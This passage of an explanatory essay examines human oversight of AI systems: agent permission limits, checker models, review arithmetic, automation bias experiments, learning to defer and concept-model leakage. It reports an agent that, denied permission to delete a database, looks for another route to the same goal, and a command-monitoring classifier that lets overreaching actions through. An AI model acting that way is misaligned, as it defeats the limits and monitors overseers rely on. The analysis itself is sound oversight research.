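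Amazon always prohibits some destructive actions, caps each agent's permissions, and uses software to generate narrower permissions for each task. The logs record which agent acted and on whose behalf. The person who deployed an agent remains responsible for any damage, even if they approved none of its steps. That could make them one of Elish's moral crumple zones. But if they chose the agent's task and permissions, they had more control over the outcome than Vasquez had over Uber's decision to switch off the Volvo's emergency braking.

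### Changes that nobody planned for

People can only write limits for problems they have thought of. Brandwine describes an agent that is asked to upgrade a database and fixates on deleting it and building a new one. Telling the agent that it lacks permission to delete doesn't help, because it looks for another way to reach the same goal. Amazon got better results by explaining that deletion would disrupt a live service and telling the agent to avoid any such disruption. That instruction also covers methods that nobody listed, but it relies on the agent to recognise which ones would disrupt the service.

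A planned change can also cause problems outside the system being changed. CERRE imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another, from a different company, uses those scores to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first company recalibrates its system under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may work less well even though nobody has changed it. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider how a change affects the rest of their device, but that wouldn't necessarily cover another company's product.

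Defenders of advance limits reply that a plan should never be the only safeguard. Paulsen, an FDA official, presents change control plans together with monitoring after a device goes on sale. Monitoring can pick up a fault whatever its cause, if it measures results. Suppose a retrained network in the benefits office becomes more confident about part-month statements, and an extra 2% of automatic payments go wrongly to delivery riders. The test on old claims would miss this if those claims included no such statements. But total errors would double to 4%, and the weekly check of 50 payments would then have about a one-in-three chance of halting the system each week. The office would probably find the problem within a month. Until then, at 500 automatic payments a week, it would overpay ten riders every week.

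Mathematical guarantees may eventually help. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) develops a theory for an AI system that judges one study after another while its decision procedure keeps changing. For each study, the system can accept a finding, decline to accept it, or defer to a human expert. The aim is to keep the rate of false findings below a fixed limit throughout. In the benefits office, the equivalent would be a guarantee that wrongful payments stay below a set limit after every retraining. The managers would still have to choose which errors to limit, and a limit on wrongful payments alone would not help people whose valid claims got stuck in investigation.

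### A checker with the same blind spot

Replacing the caseworker with a second model helps only if the two models make different mistakes. If the benefits office used a similar network to check the first one, both might read the rider's two-week statement as a fall in income. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses early evidence that AI judges (models that grade other models' answers) share errors even across model families. Automated monitors also miss some of the behaviour they are supposed to catch.

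Anthropic responds by giving the checker different information. Its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve a dangerous command. When Anthropic included the explanations and the results of earlier commands, the classifier did worse on cases where the agent had overstepped.

This protects against a misleading argument, but not against a misunderstanding that both models share. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. If the agent and the classifier both read the request too broadly, the classifier can let the overwrite through.

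For some errors, a much simpler checker would be more independent. The benefits office could use a short program that reads the dates on each statement and blocks automatic payment if they cover less than a full month. The program would not rely on anything the network had learned, so it would catch the rider's claim however confident the network was. But someone would have to know about part-month statements before they could write the program.

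People can also check the machine that does the checking. In a 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked how manufacturers should evaluate a machine that supervises another machine. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes that any update an AI judge selects should also go through an independent clinical evaluation. In the benefits office, the weekly check of 50 payments could test the checking machine, as long as the person doing it reads the documents before seeing either machine's conclusions.

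## Can people tell when the system is wrong?

In the benefits office, the weekly check of 50 payments works only if the person doing it notices the wrong ones. The caseworker's signature and any correction to a concept or rule also depend on people noticing errors. How good people need to be at this depends on how often the system is wrong.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose that a share *e* of the system's outputs are wrong. The reviewer fixes a share *h* of these errors, but also wrongly overrides a share *f* of the correct outputs. Review then reduces the number of wrong decisions only if:

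*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

The left side is the errors that the reviewer removes and the right side is the errors that the reviewer adds, both as shares of all cases. Here are the results for 1,000 claims and a caseworker who fixes 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 4% of correct results:

| System's error rate | Wrong before review | Errors fixed | Errors added | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
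| 20% | 200 | 120 | 32 | 112 |
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 36 | 76 |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 38 | 58 |
| 2% | 20 | 12 | 39 | 47 |

The caseworker is equally good in every row. When the network is wrong 10% of the time, review cuts the number of errors from 100 to 76, but when the network is wrong 5% of the time, the same review raises it from 50 to 58. Review breaks even when *e* equals *f* / (*f* + *h*), which is 6.25% for this caseworker.

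When the system is good, needless overrides matter a great deal because most of its outputs are correct. At a 5% error rate, a caseworker who learned to fix 90% of errors instead of 60% would cut the total from 58 to 43. Still fixing 60% but wrongly overriding 1% of correct results instead of 4% would cut it to about 30. Telling caseworkers to be more suspicious could raise both *h* and *f*, and so increase the total.

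This treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they may not be. If letting an error through is five times as bad as a needless override, the caseworker's break-even point falls to about 1.3%. In the benefits office, a wrong payment can leave someone in debt, while a needless override delays money that someone may need for rent. The managers have to decide how to weigh these harms before they can say whether review helps.

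Reviewers may also miss a larger share of a system's errors as the system improves, because errors become rarer. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research on the "prevalence effect", in which people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The effect also occurs in airport security and breast cancer screening.

People may also try less hard. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) describes a study in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), recruiters with a high-quality AI read the applications less carefully and did worse than those with a deliberately imperfect one. If *h* falls along with *e*, review becomes harmful sooner than the table suggests.

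### Doctors with a failing heart-sound classifier

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI gets worse while people are using it. Their randomised study, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, recruited 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with an AI's help.

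The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations by hand so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had broken. The study therefore tested real people with a system that changed over time, though the changes were scripted.

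The doctors' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI alone scored 90% in the first block, so the doctors made its results worse. They must have overridden between 10% and 21% of its correct recommendations, depending on how many of its errors they fixed. In the last block every recommendation was wrong, so the doctors rejected 58% of them, compared with the 50% they would have rejected by tossing a coin.

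Half of the participants gave their own answer to each recording before they saw the AI's. The accuracy of these unaided answers stayed about the same throughout the study, and from the second block onwards they were more accurate than the answers people gave with the AI's help. The doctors could still hear the difference between normal and abnormal hearts, but they changed some of their correct answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's.

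Few of the 48 participants realised that the AI had become less reliable. Six mentioned it afterwards, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Participants' confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy made people doubt themselves instead of the AI.

They propose two possible standards for successful oversight. One requires the person and the AI together to do better than the AI alone, and the other requires them to do at least as well as the person alone. The doctors failed the first standard while the AI performed well and the second after the AI deteriorated.

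The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness might explain some of the decline, although the unaided answers stayed steady, which makes this less likely. The participants also had no patient to examine and little information beyond the recording. A real clinic would give them more information but also more distractions. Most real faults would also be much subtler than an AI that is suddenly wrong every time. For example, a monthly retraining that makes the benefits network slightly worse at part-month statements would probably be harder to notice.

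### People, AI and the two together

The first block of the heart-sound study fits a wider pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment tested real people alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, where *g* is the difference between two averages in standard deviations), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). On average, the organisation would have made better decisions by using only the stronger of the two.

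It mattered a lot which one was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person lost some of its advantage (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single set of experiments, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
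| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it. Someone who knows birds can see that the AI has confused two species, but someone who can't recognise a fake review has little basis for overruling an AI that can. If this is right, human review works best on tasks people already do well, which are the ones organisations have the least reason to automate.

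The newest evidence still shows losses, though earlier results gave some reason to think they were disappearing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

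The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. Only 30 papers were checked by hand at each stage of the agents' work. Still, the results agree in direction across two largely separate collections of studies, one mostly about older kinds of AI and one about generative AI.

The averages cover very different tasks, so they don't show how the benefits office's own caseworkers will do. Given these averages, though, an office whose network is already better than its staff should expect adding a reviewer to reduce accuracy somewhat, unless it has evidence to the contrary.

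### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Automation bias can be very strong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy dropped from 80% to 20%.

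People can also trust a system too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight.

The same people can trust an AI too much in some cases and too little in others. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested doctors and medical students on ear infections, with a fictitious AI that was right 86% of the time. The AI improved accuracy overall. The students, followed by the least experienced doctors, were the most likely to accept its diagnosis when it was wrong, and also the most likely to stick to their own wrong diagnosis when it was right.

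This suggests that the underlying problem is often a lack of skill at the task. Someone who can't tell whether an ear is infected can't judge advice about it either, and a warning about automation bias won't change that. The AI in the mammogram and ear experiments was fictitious and didn't adapt to its users, so neither experiment shows what happens when people work with a changing system for months.

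### Explanations, feedback and deciding first

An explanation might help a reviewer see why an output is wrong, but in the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 update, experiments that included explanations showed a larger improvement over people working alone. That comparison is exploratory, and those experiments may differ from the others in many ways.

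Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the earlier experiments gave people no chance to learn. They went back to the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants were told the right answer after each case in only ten. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice or feedback.

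In experiments with explanations but no feedback, people working with AI did clearly worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.31). With both, they did somewhat better (*g* = 0.30), although the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. Only 24 of the 370 results had both, and no experiment assigned feedback at random. The finding therefore doesn't yet show that feedback works, but it is a good reason to run experiments that assign it at random.

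Suppose the benefits network's explanation for the delivery rider's result is that the latest statement shows lower earnings than the one before. This sounds reasonable. A caseworker who later hears that several claims with this explanation led to overpayments will start to check the dates. Caseworkers in the office now never hear this, so they will go on finding the explanation reasonable.

People can also miss a system's errors when they get feedback. Khusainov (2026), in the Russian news article *Doctors kept trusting mistaken AI suggestions despite recovery data*, reports that Vinas, Blanco and Matute ran two online experiments with 223 doctors. The doctors decided whether to give fictional patients an unproven drug. An AI first classified each patient as more or less likely to respond, and after each decision the doctors learned whether the patient had recovered. Many kept following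 the AI's classification even though the recoveries contradicted it, and in one experiment they didn't notice that the drug had no effect.

Recovery is an ambiguous signal because patients can get better without treatment. Berger and colleagues warn that noisy or delayed feedback makes learning harder. The benefits office could give its caseworkers much clearer feedback, such as "this statement covered two weeks", if somebody established the right answer for a sample of claims.

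Green and Sterz et al. both mention another proposed remedy, which is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. This should reduce anchoring. In the heart-sound study it made no difference overall, but in the last block, when the AI was always wrong, participants who decided first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

The study had only 24 people in each group and deliberately put a mismatched picture on the screen, so it is weak evidence that deciding first does harm. It more strongly suggests that deciding first isn't enough, because people can form a correct opinion and then give it up.

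Deciding first also leaves a useful record of what people thought before the AI influenced them. In the heart-sound study, disagreement between the doctors' first answers and the AI's must have risen steeply as the AI failed. Comparing the two across all the doctors could have revealed the fault, which most individual doctors missed. Schlicker and colleagues similarly think hospitals and developers are better placed to detect malfunctions than a doctor busy with one patient.

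### Sending people the cases they are better at

In all of these experiments, people judge an answer the AI has already given. In "learning to defer", the system instead chooses which cases to answer and passes the rest to a person, who decides them alone.

*AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with an older method, learning to reject, in which handing over a case carries a fixed penalty. The benefits office's rule that any claim below 90% goes to a caseworker is a simple example. It ignores whether the caseworker is likely to do better.

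Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the rule that minimises the total number of errors. The system should defer whenever:

P(the person is right on this case) ≥ P(the system's most likely answer is right on this case)

Suppose the network's confidence is 70% on a claim with tangled business accounts, and caseworkers get such claims right 60% of the time. The office's 90% rule would send the claim to a caseworker, but Mozannar and Sontag's rule would leave it with the network. If the network's confidence is 92% on a claim with a handwritten letter, and caseworkers get these right 98% of the time, Mozannar and Sontag's rule would send the claim to a caseworker. The office can also subtract an amount for the caseworker's time from the left side of the rule, so that the network defers only when the caseworker is better by at least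 that amount.

To learn when to defer, the system needs past cases with both the right answer and the person's answer. It treats "defer" as one more possible answer and assigns a probability to each. For every past case, the training penalty is −log *p*(right answer), plus −log *p*(defer) if the person got that case right. The second term makes deferring more likely on the kinds of case people handle well. Learning to answer and defer together lets the system concentrate on the cases people find hard. Mozannar and Sontag tested this with simulated experts and stored human answers, not with people using the system live.

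Learning to defer prevents needless overrides because nobody reviews the cases the system keeps. But this means nobody catches the system's confident mistakes. The rule also depends on how accurately the system estimates the two probabilities.

The standard method also assumes that a person's chance of being right depends only on the case, but in practice the time of day and the other cases the system has sent matter too.

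*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. The paper's system therefore treats a person's chance of being right as something that varies over time, and estimates it from the usual pattern of the session and the person's recent results.

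The tests used photographs of ten kinds of object and simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. The version that tracks recent results raised accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points over the standard method. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave similar gains, though the smallest was too uncertain to count as an improvement. Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern in the expert's accuracy, since withholding all information about the expert's recent results lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points.

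Recent results matter more when someone has an unusual day, but the system gets them only for the cases it defers. If it stops sending claims to a tired caseworker, it can't detect when the caseworker has recovered. It also takes over more work when it rates the caseworker as unreliable, which is dangerous if the system is the one making mistakes. Mou and colleagues say that people should still be able to override it, and that nobody should use the accuracy records to monitor individual workers. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) adds experts who aren't always available, but these are simulated too.

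Pesenti and colleagues tested the other half of the assumption with human participants. They first showed that deferral can send people a disproportionate share of rare cases. In a set of chest X-rays, about 3% of the training examples belonged to the rarer class. Systems that deferred a tenth of all cases to people deferred between 38% and 48% of the rare ones.

They then asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies that a system had deferred. People correctly classified 62% of the smooth galaxies when 90% of the images showed smooth galaxies, 72% when half did, and 79% when 10% did. Accuracy on the other kind of galaxy moved in the opposite direction. The system didn't change during the experiment, and participants got no feedback.

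This is the opposite of the prevalence effect, in which people miss whatever is rare. Pesenti and colleagues think that after a long run of identical answers, people start to feel that a different one is due. A caseworker who has chosen "investigate" thirty times in a row might pay the next claim just because of that feeling. Whichever effect is stronger in a given workplace, a person's accuracy on randomly chosen cases is a poor predictor of their accuracy on the cases a system selects for them.

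A hybrid system could also defer a single concept to a person instead of the whole decision. The benefits network might have a caseworker judge only whether the documents conflict, then use the rules to decide the case. This helps only if people can judge the concept reliably. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found, in an experiment with simulated experts, no advantage in handing over concepts that the experts might get wrong.

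### What would settle the question

A convincing trial would use an organisation's own staff, working on their ordinary cases for several weeks. It would measure the staff alone, the staff with the system, and the system alone, which most studies of generative AI leave out. It would also randomly vary the system's error rate and whether staff learn the right answers afterwards. Researchers could then estimate *h* and *f* at each error rate and see whether review still removes more errors than it adds as the system improves.

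If it does, the first view is right about that kind of work, provided the staff had the power, knowledge and independence that view requires. If trained staff with enough time and clear feedback still add more errors than they remove, Green's doubts about case-by-case review would be very hard to answer.

The main practical difficulty in estimating *h* is that good systems make few errors. Researchers need roughly 90 errors to estimate it to within about ten percentage points. If the system is wrong 2% of the time, they need about 4,600 cases to find that many, and the office may retrain the network before anyone has reviewed them all.

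Planting known errors, as Neely suggests in *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), would be much faster than waiting for real ones. But it makes errors more common, which may change how often people notice them. A trial could check for this by planting different numbers of errors for different staff.

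## Do readable concepts and rules show how the system decides?

Reviewers who can't tell whether an answer is wrong might do better if they could read the reasons for it. In the benefits office, the caseworker sees the values of "income has fallen" and "documents conflict", along with the rule that applied. This display explains the decision only if nothing else influenced the result and each concept means what its name suggests. A system can be very accurate even when neither condition holds.

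### How a concept bottleneck works

In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network first scores the input on each named concept. A second part, usually a simple one, then computes the answer from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) applied this design to knee X-rays and to 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and its accuracy was competitive with that of ordinary networks.

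The benefits network has a similar structure, but its second stage is a pair of written rules, while most concept bottleneck models learn theirs from data. The office also trains its network only on final decisions. Concept bottleneck models usually learn from examples in which people have labelled the concepts too, often with a training penalty of this form:

penalty = *λ* × (error on the concepts) + (error on the answer)

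The number *λ* sets how much the concept labels count in training. If it is zero, they have no effect, and the result is an ordinary network with names attached to some of its values.

The scores that pass to the second stage can be "hard", meaning yes or no, or "soft", such as a probability of 0.9. Soft scores often give more accurate answers, but they can also carry information unrelated to the concept.

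### Information that the names don't reveal

Researchers call this extra information "leakage". Suppose caseworkers always investigate claimants with large savings, but nobody has defined a concept for savings. The network can fit those decisions by lowering its score for "income has fallen" from 0.95 to 0.6 whenever a bank statement shows a large balance. Both scores round to "yes", so a test of concept accuracy would count both as correct. But 0.6 is too low for automatic payment, so the claim goes to a caseworker, who sees a score that seems to reflect uncertainty about income.

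*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. The model may therefore store signs of spread in its score for aggressiveness, and a doctor reading that score would have no way to know.

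They measure leakage by comparing the model's score for a concept, *ĉ*, with the concept's true value, *c*. If *y* is the right answer, the leakage for one concept is:

max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*; *y*) − *I*(*c*; *y*)] / *H*(*y*))

Here *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the answer before the concept is known, and *I* is how much of that uncertainty the concept removes. Suppose half of all claimants have lost income, half of each group have large savings, and no documents conflict. The office should pay only the quarter who have lost income and have no large savings. Knowing whether income has really fallen removes about 38% of the uncertainty about the right result. The network's score removes all of it, because 0.95 always means "pay" and any lower score means "investigate". The leakage is therefore about 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

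Concept accuracy can miss this completely. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on computer-generated pictures of shapes, and both were 100% accurate on the concepts and the answers. A program then replaced every concept score with the true value, simulating a user who is always right. One model did as well as possible with those values, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. The second model had evidently been relying on other information in the scores.

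*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of concept bottleneck model on three sets of stored images, with no human users and no changes to the models during the tests. One set had 158 object classes but only 40 concepts, all of them object parts. Even a classifier given the true yes-or-no values of those concepts could identify only about 12% of the objects. Models with hard concepts identified 9% to 10%, but those with soft concepts identified 71% to 75%. Most of the soft-concept models' accuracy must have come from information that the concept names don't reveal.

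Hard concepts showed almost no leakage on any of the three sets. They reduced accuracy only slightly on the bird photographs, where the list of concepts was more complete. An office could therefore prevent most leakage by passing only yes-or-no values to its rules, but it might then find that its list of concepts is too short.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that concept lists are nearly always incomplete in practice, so models need some leakage to be usefully accurate. On this view, leakage is benign if the model still responds properly when a person supplies the right concepts, and designers can train models to do this. The paper adds that when the list is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions.

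This is a good reason to use leaky models as tools that people can correct, but a weaker reason to use them to explain decisions. A hard model that lacks a concept for savings will make visible mistakes about people with savings, but a leaky model may get those cases right while the screen shows their income as uncertain, so nobody learns that a concept is missing.

A low leakage score doesn't prove that the display is faithful either. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one of four designs scored almost zero because it predicted the answer directly from the image, which left little to leak through its concepts.

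### Right values from the wrong evidence

A network can also label a concept correctly by detecting something else. Alshami and colleagues tested models on synthetic pictures of birds in which one feature had been replaced with one the species doesn't normally have. Most of the models were about 95% accurate on the concepts in ordinary photographs, but all six kinds of model detected the new feature only 28% to 34% of the time, which is worse than chance.

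This probably happens because the models recognise the species and report the features it usually has. The 2020 bird experiment made this easy, because it treated all birds of a species as having the same features. Similarly, if most delivery riders in the benefits office's old files had lost income, the network might learn to report "income has fallen" whenever it finds a delivery company's name on a payslip.

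Alshami and colleagues also measured how much of the evidence for a concept came from the correct part of the picture. For birds, the models' averages ranged from 26% to 40% with one method of tracing the evidence and from 53% to 68% with another, so the exact figures don't mean much. For the image set with the smallest parts, every method gave 10% or less.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Concept labels at least specify what each concept should mean. Many neurosymbolic systems have no such labels and learn only from final answers, on the assumption that the rules will force the concepts to take on the right meanings. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) explain why this can fail. A network can learn a reasoning shortcut, in which it satisfies every rule using concepts that have the wrong meanings.

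The simplest proof uses two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1. The rule is exclusive-or, which outputs 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. In training, the network receives the pictures and the right output, but nobody tells it which digit is in which picture. Suppose it learns to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0:

| True digits | Digits the network reports | Right output | Output from the reported digits |
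|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

There are no other cases, so this network always gives the right output, although every digit it reports is wrong.

The proof also works when the network is uncertain. Let *s* and *t* be the probabilities it gives to the two digits being 1, and treat them as independent. The probability of output 1 is then:

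*s*(1 − *t*) + *t*(1 − *s*)

Swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 replaces *s* with 1 − *s* and *t* with 1 − *t*. The expression becomes (1 − *s*)*t* + (1 − *t*)*s*, which is the same as before. Training on final answers depends only on this probability, so it can't favour the network that reads the digits correctly over the one that swaps them, even with more examples of the same kind.

If the task were to add the digits, the same swap would fail, because the system would read two zeros as two ones and answer 2 instead of 0. Shortcuts are possible when several combinations of concepts lead to the same answer and the network is flexible enough to learn a wrong one.

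The benefits office's rules allow this because two yes-or-no concepts have four combinations, and three of them lead to "investigate". Suppose the network outputs "income has fallen" for every claimant, and "documents conflict" exactly when the correct result is "investigate". Every decision is correct, but people whose wages stayed the same and whose documents are consistent are now recorded as having conflicting documents. If the office later adds a rule that sends cases with conflicting documents to its fraud team, those people become fraud suspects.

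A network can also satisfy the rule "if P, then Q" by never reporting P, as *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes. This is most likely when the network has few labelled answers and learns mainly from the rules.

### Pedestrians and red lights

Marconato and colleagues' main example is a self-driving car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". A network that reports pedestrians as red lights still makes the car stop every time it should. But the error shows up in the explanation, because the car stops for a pedestrian and gives a red light as the reason.

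Suppose engineers reuse the network in an autonomous ambulance and add a rule that lets it cross red lights in an emergency. During an emergency, a pedestrian steps into the road, the network mistakes the pedestrian for a red light, and the ambulance keeps going. The new rule is sensible and the network hasn't changed, but confusing pedestrians with red lights is now dangerous because the ambulance no longer always stops for a red light.

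Safety checks can fail for the same reason. Engineers might prove mathematically that the car stops whenever "pedestrian" is true. Even if the proof is valid, it doesn't guarantee that the car will stop for a person in the road if the network reports that person as something else.

The ambulance example is hypothetical, but networks do learn shortcuts. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) trained three kinds of neurosymbolic system on every combination of inputs in a version of exclusive-or with three digits. They collected 30 nearly perfect models of each kind, and all 90 had learned a shortcut. When the task was to add two digits from 0 to 9, between 83% and 100% of the models learned one.

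They also trained one system on real scenes from a car's camera, with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. Its F1 score was 71.4 out of 100 on the actions but only 39.4 on the concepts. An F1 score falls when a system misses things or reports things that aren't there. As in the digit experiments, the researchers compared the results with stored answers, and no drivers took part.

### What the remedies achieve

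One remedy is to make the same network process each object separately. In the experiment with three digits, this removed every shortcut. Swapping 0 and 1 then flips all three digits, which changes the output, so training penalises the swap. With two digits, the swap leaves the output unchanged and the shortcut survives. The remedy also requires dividing the input into objects, which is much harder for a street scene than for a row of digits.

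Adding a second task can remove shortcuts that the first one allows. Suppose a network is trained on two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. If it also has to give the products, this misreading produces an error, because the first pair gives 18 instead of 20. In the 2023 experiments, learning both tasks together raised the concept scores to nearly 100.

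People can also label some of the concepts. In the driving experiment, this raised the concept score from 39.4 to 60.5, but the action score fell by about three points.

| What the system learned from | F1 for answers | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Digits (range across three kinds of system)** | | |
| Sums | 67.4–99.5 | 0.0 |
| Products | 98.1–100 | 37.6–78.1 |
| Sums and products | 98.3–100 | 98.3–99.8 |
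| **Driving (one kind of system)** | | |
| Actions | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Actions, with a penalty for using few concept values | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Actions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

Labels alone aren't always enough. When the researchers trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, labelling some of the digits left the three systems' concept scores between 0.1 and 21.5. Adding the penalty for using few concept values raised two of the scores to 88.0 and 98.6, but the third reached only 41.5.

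In the worst case, people would have to label every combination of concepts to rule out all shortcuts. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, there are about two million combinations, although many never occur on a real road. If the system learns its rules as well as its concepts, even accurate concepts don't guarantee that the rules are right.

Developers can look for shortcuts before training. Marconato and colleagues' 2025 overview describes software that estimates how many shortcuts a set of rules allows. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) shows with a counterexample that checking whether any two concepts could swap meanings isn't enough, because three or more can exchange meanings in a cycle. When a check finds a shortcut, developers can add a rule that separates the concepts, if a true one exists. For example, they could require that a red light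 and a green light never occur together, which makes it harder for the system to confuse red lights with pedestrians.

A third approach leaves the shortcuts in place but warns people about them. A method called *bears* trains five to ten networks to give the concepts different meanings while still getting the answers right. One network might report pedestrians as red lights, while another does the reverse. Their averaged predictions are uncertain about both concepts but confident about green lights, which all the networks agree on. In the exclusive-or task, a digit that could be either 0 or 1 should get a probability of 50% for each.

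Ordinary systems rarely indicate which concepts are unreliable, and they tend to assign high confidence to concepts they get wrong. According to the overview, *bears* made systems considerably better at flagging unreliable concepts. A newer method, NeSyDM, matched or improved on *bears* with a single network.

These warnings also reduce the amount of labelling needed, because people can focus on the concepts on which the networks disagree. In the benefits office, if the networks disagreed about "documents conflict", the managers would know to collect labels for that concept first. Agreement would be less informative, since all the networks could have learned the same shortcut.

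### Language models with rules and graphs

Many newer hybrid systems don't train a network from scratch. Stein and Naik (2025) argue in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* for prompting a large pretrained model and combining it with a written program. This should prevent some shortcuts, because a model trained on huge numbers of captioned pictures has probably already learned to tell people from traffic lights, whether or not the driving rules require it.

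Marconato and colleagues think this is plausible but point out that such models still miss some basic visual concepts. They also describe a 2025 study of language models that wrote both the concepts and the program for a task. Some of the concepts had little connection to the input, yet the answers were highly accurate. The overview calls such concepts "symbol hallucinations" and leaves open how closely they relate to reasoning shortcuts.

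A similar problem arises when a language model uses a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links, such as "Tolkien, born in, Bloemfontein". Suppose someone asks which city in the Orange Free State was the birthplace of the writer of *The Lord of the Rings*. The system can follow the links from the book to Tolkien and from Tolkien to Bloemfontein. But the answer may instead come from a fact the model memorized in training, or from an association between the Orange Free State and its best-known city. The user gets the right answer either way, and a display of the links would look equally convincing.

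*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) records whether the graph produced each answer, the model chose it from options the graph had narrowed, or the model answered from memory. The paper's "knowledge grounded rate" uses these records to measure how much a system's answers depend on the graph.

In *KG-TRACES* (2025), the language model marks each step of its reasoning as taken from the graph or inferred. Another AI model checked these marks on 300 questions by assessing whether the graph supported each claim. This can expose false marks, but a claim can match the graph even if the model drew it from its training data. A stronger test would be to change Tolkien's birthplace in a copy of the graph and check whether the answer changes. Reading the model's explanation would not replace this test, because a language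 model's written reasoning can leave out things that affected its answer.

### What a caseworker can conclude

The caseworker can safely conclude that the values on the screen produced the result if the software applies written rules to those values, but not if it used the rules only during training.

The caseworker can also compare each value with the documents. If the screen shows a conflict but the documents agree with each other, something is wrong. A correct value is weaker evidence that the system is working properly, because a network that reports a conflict on every claim it sends for investigation will still be right about any whose documents do conflict.

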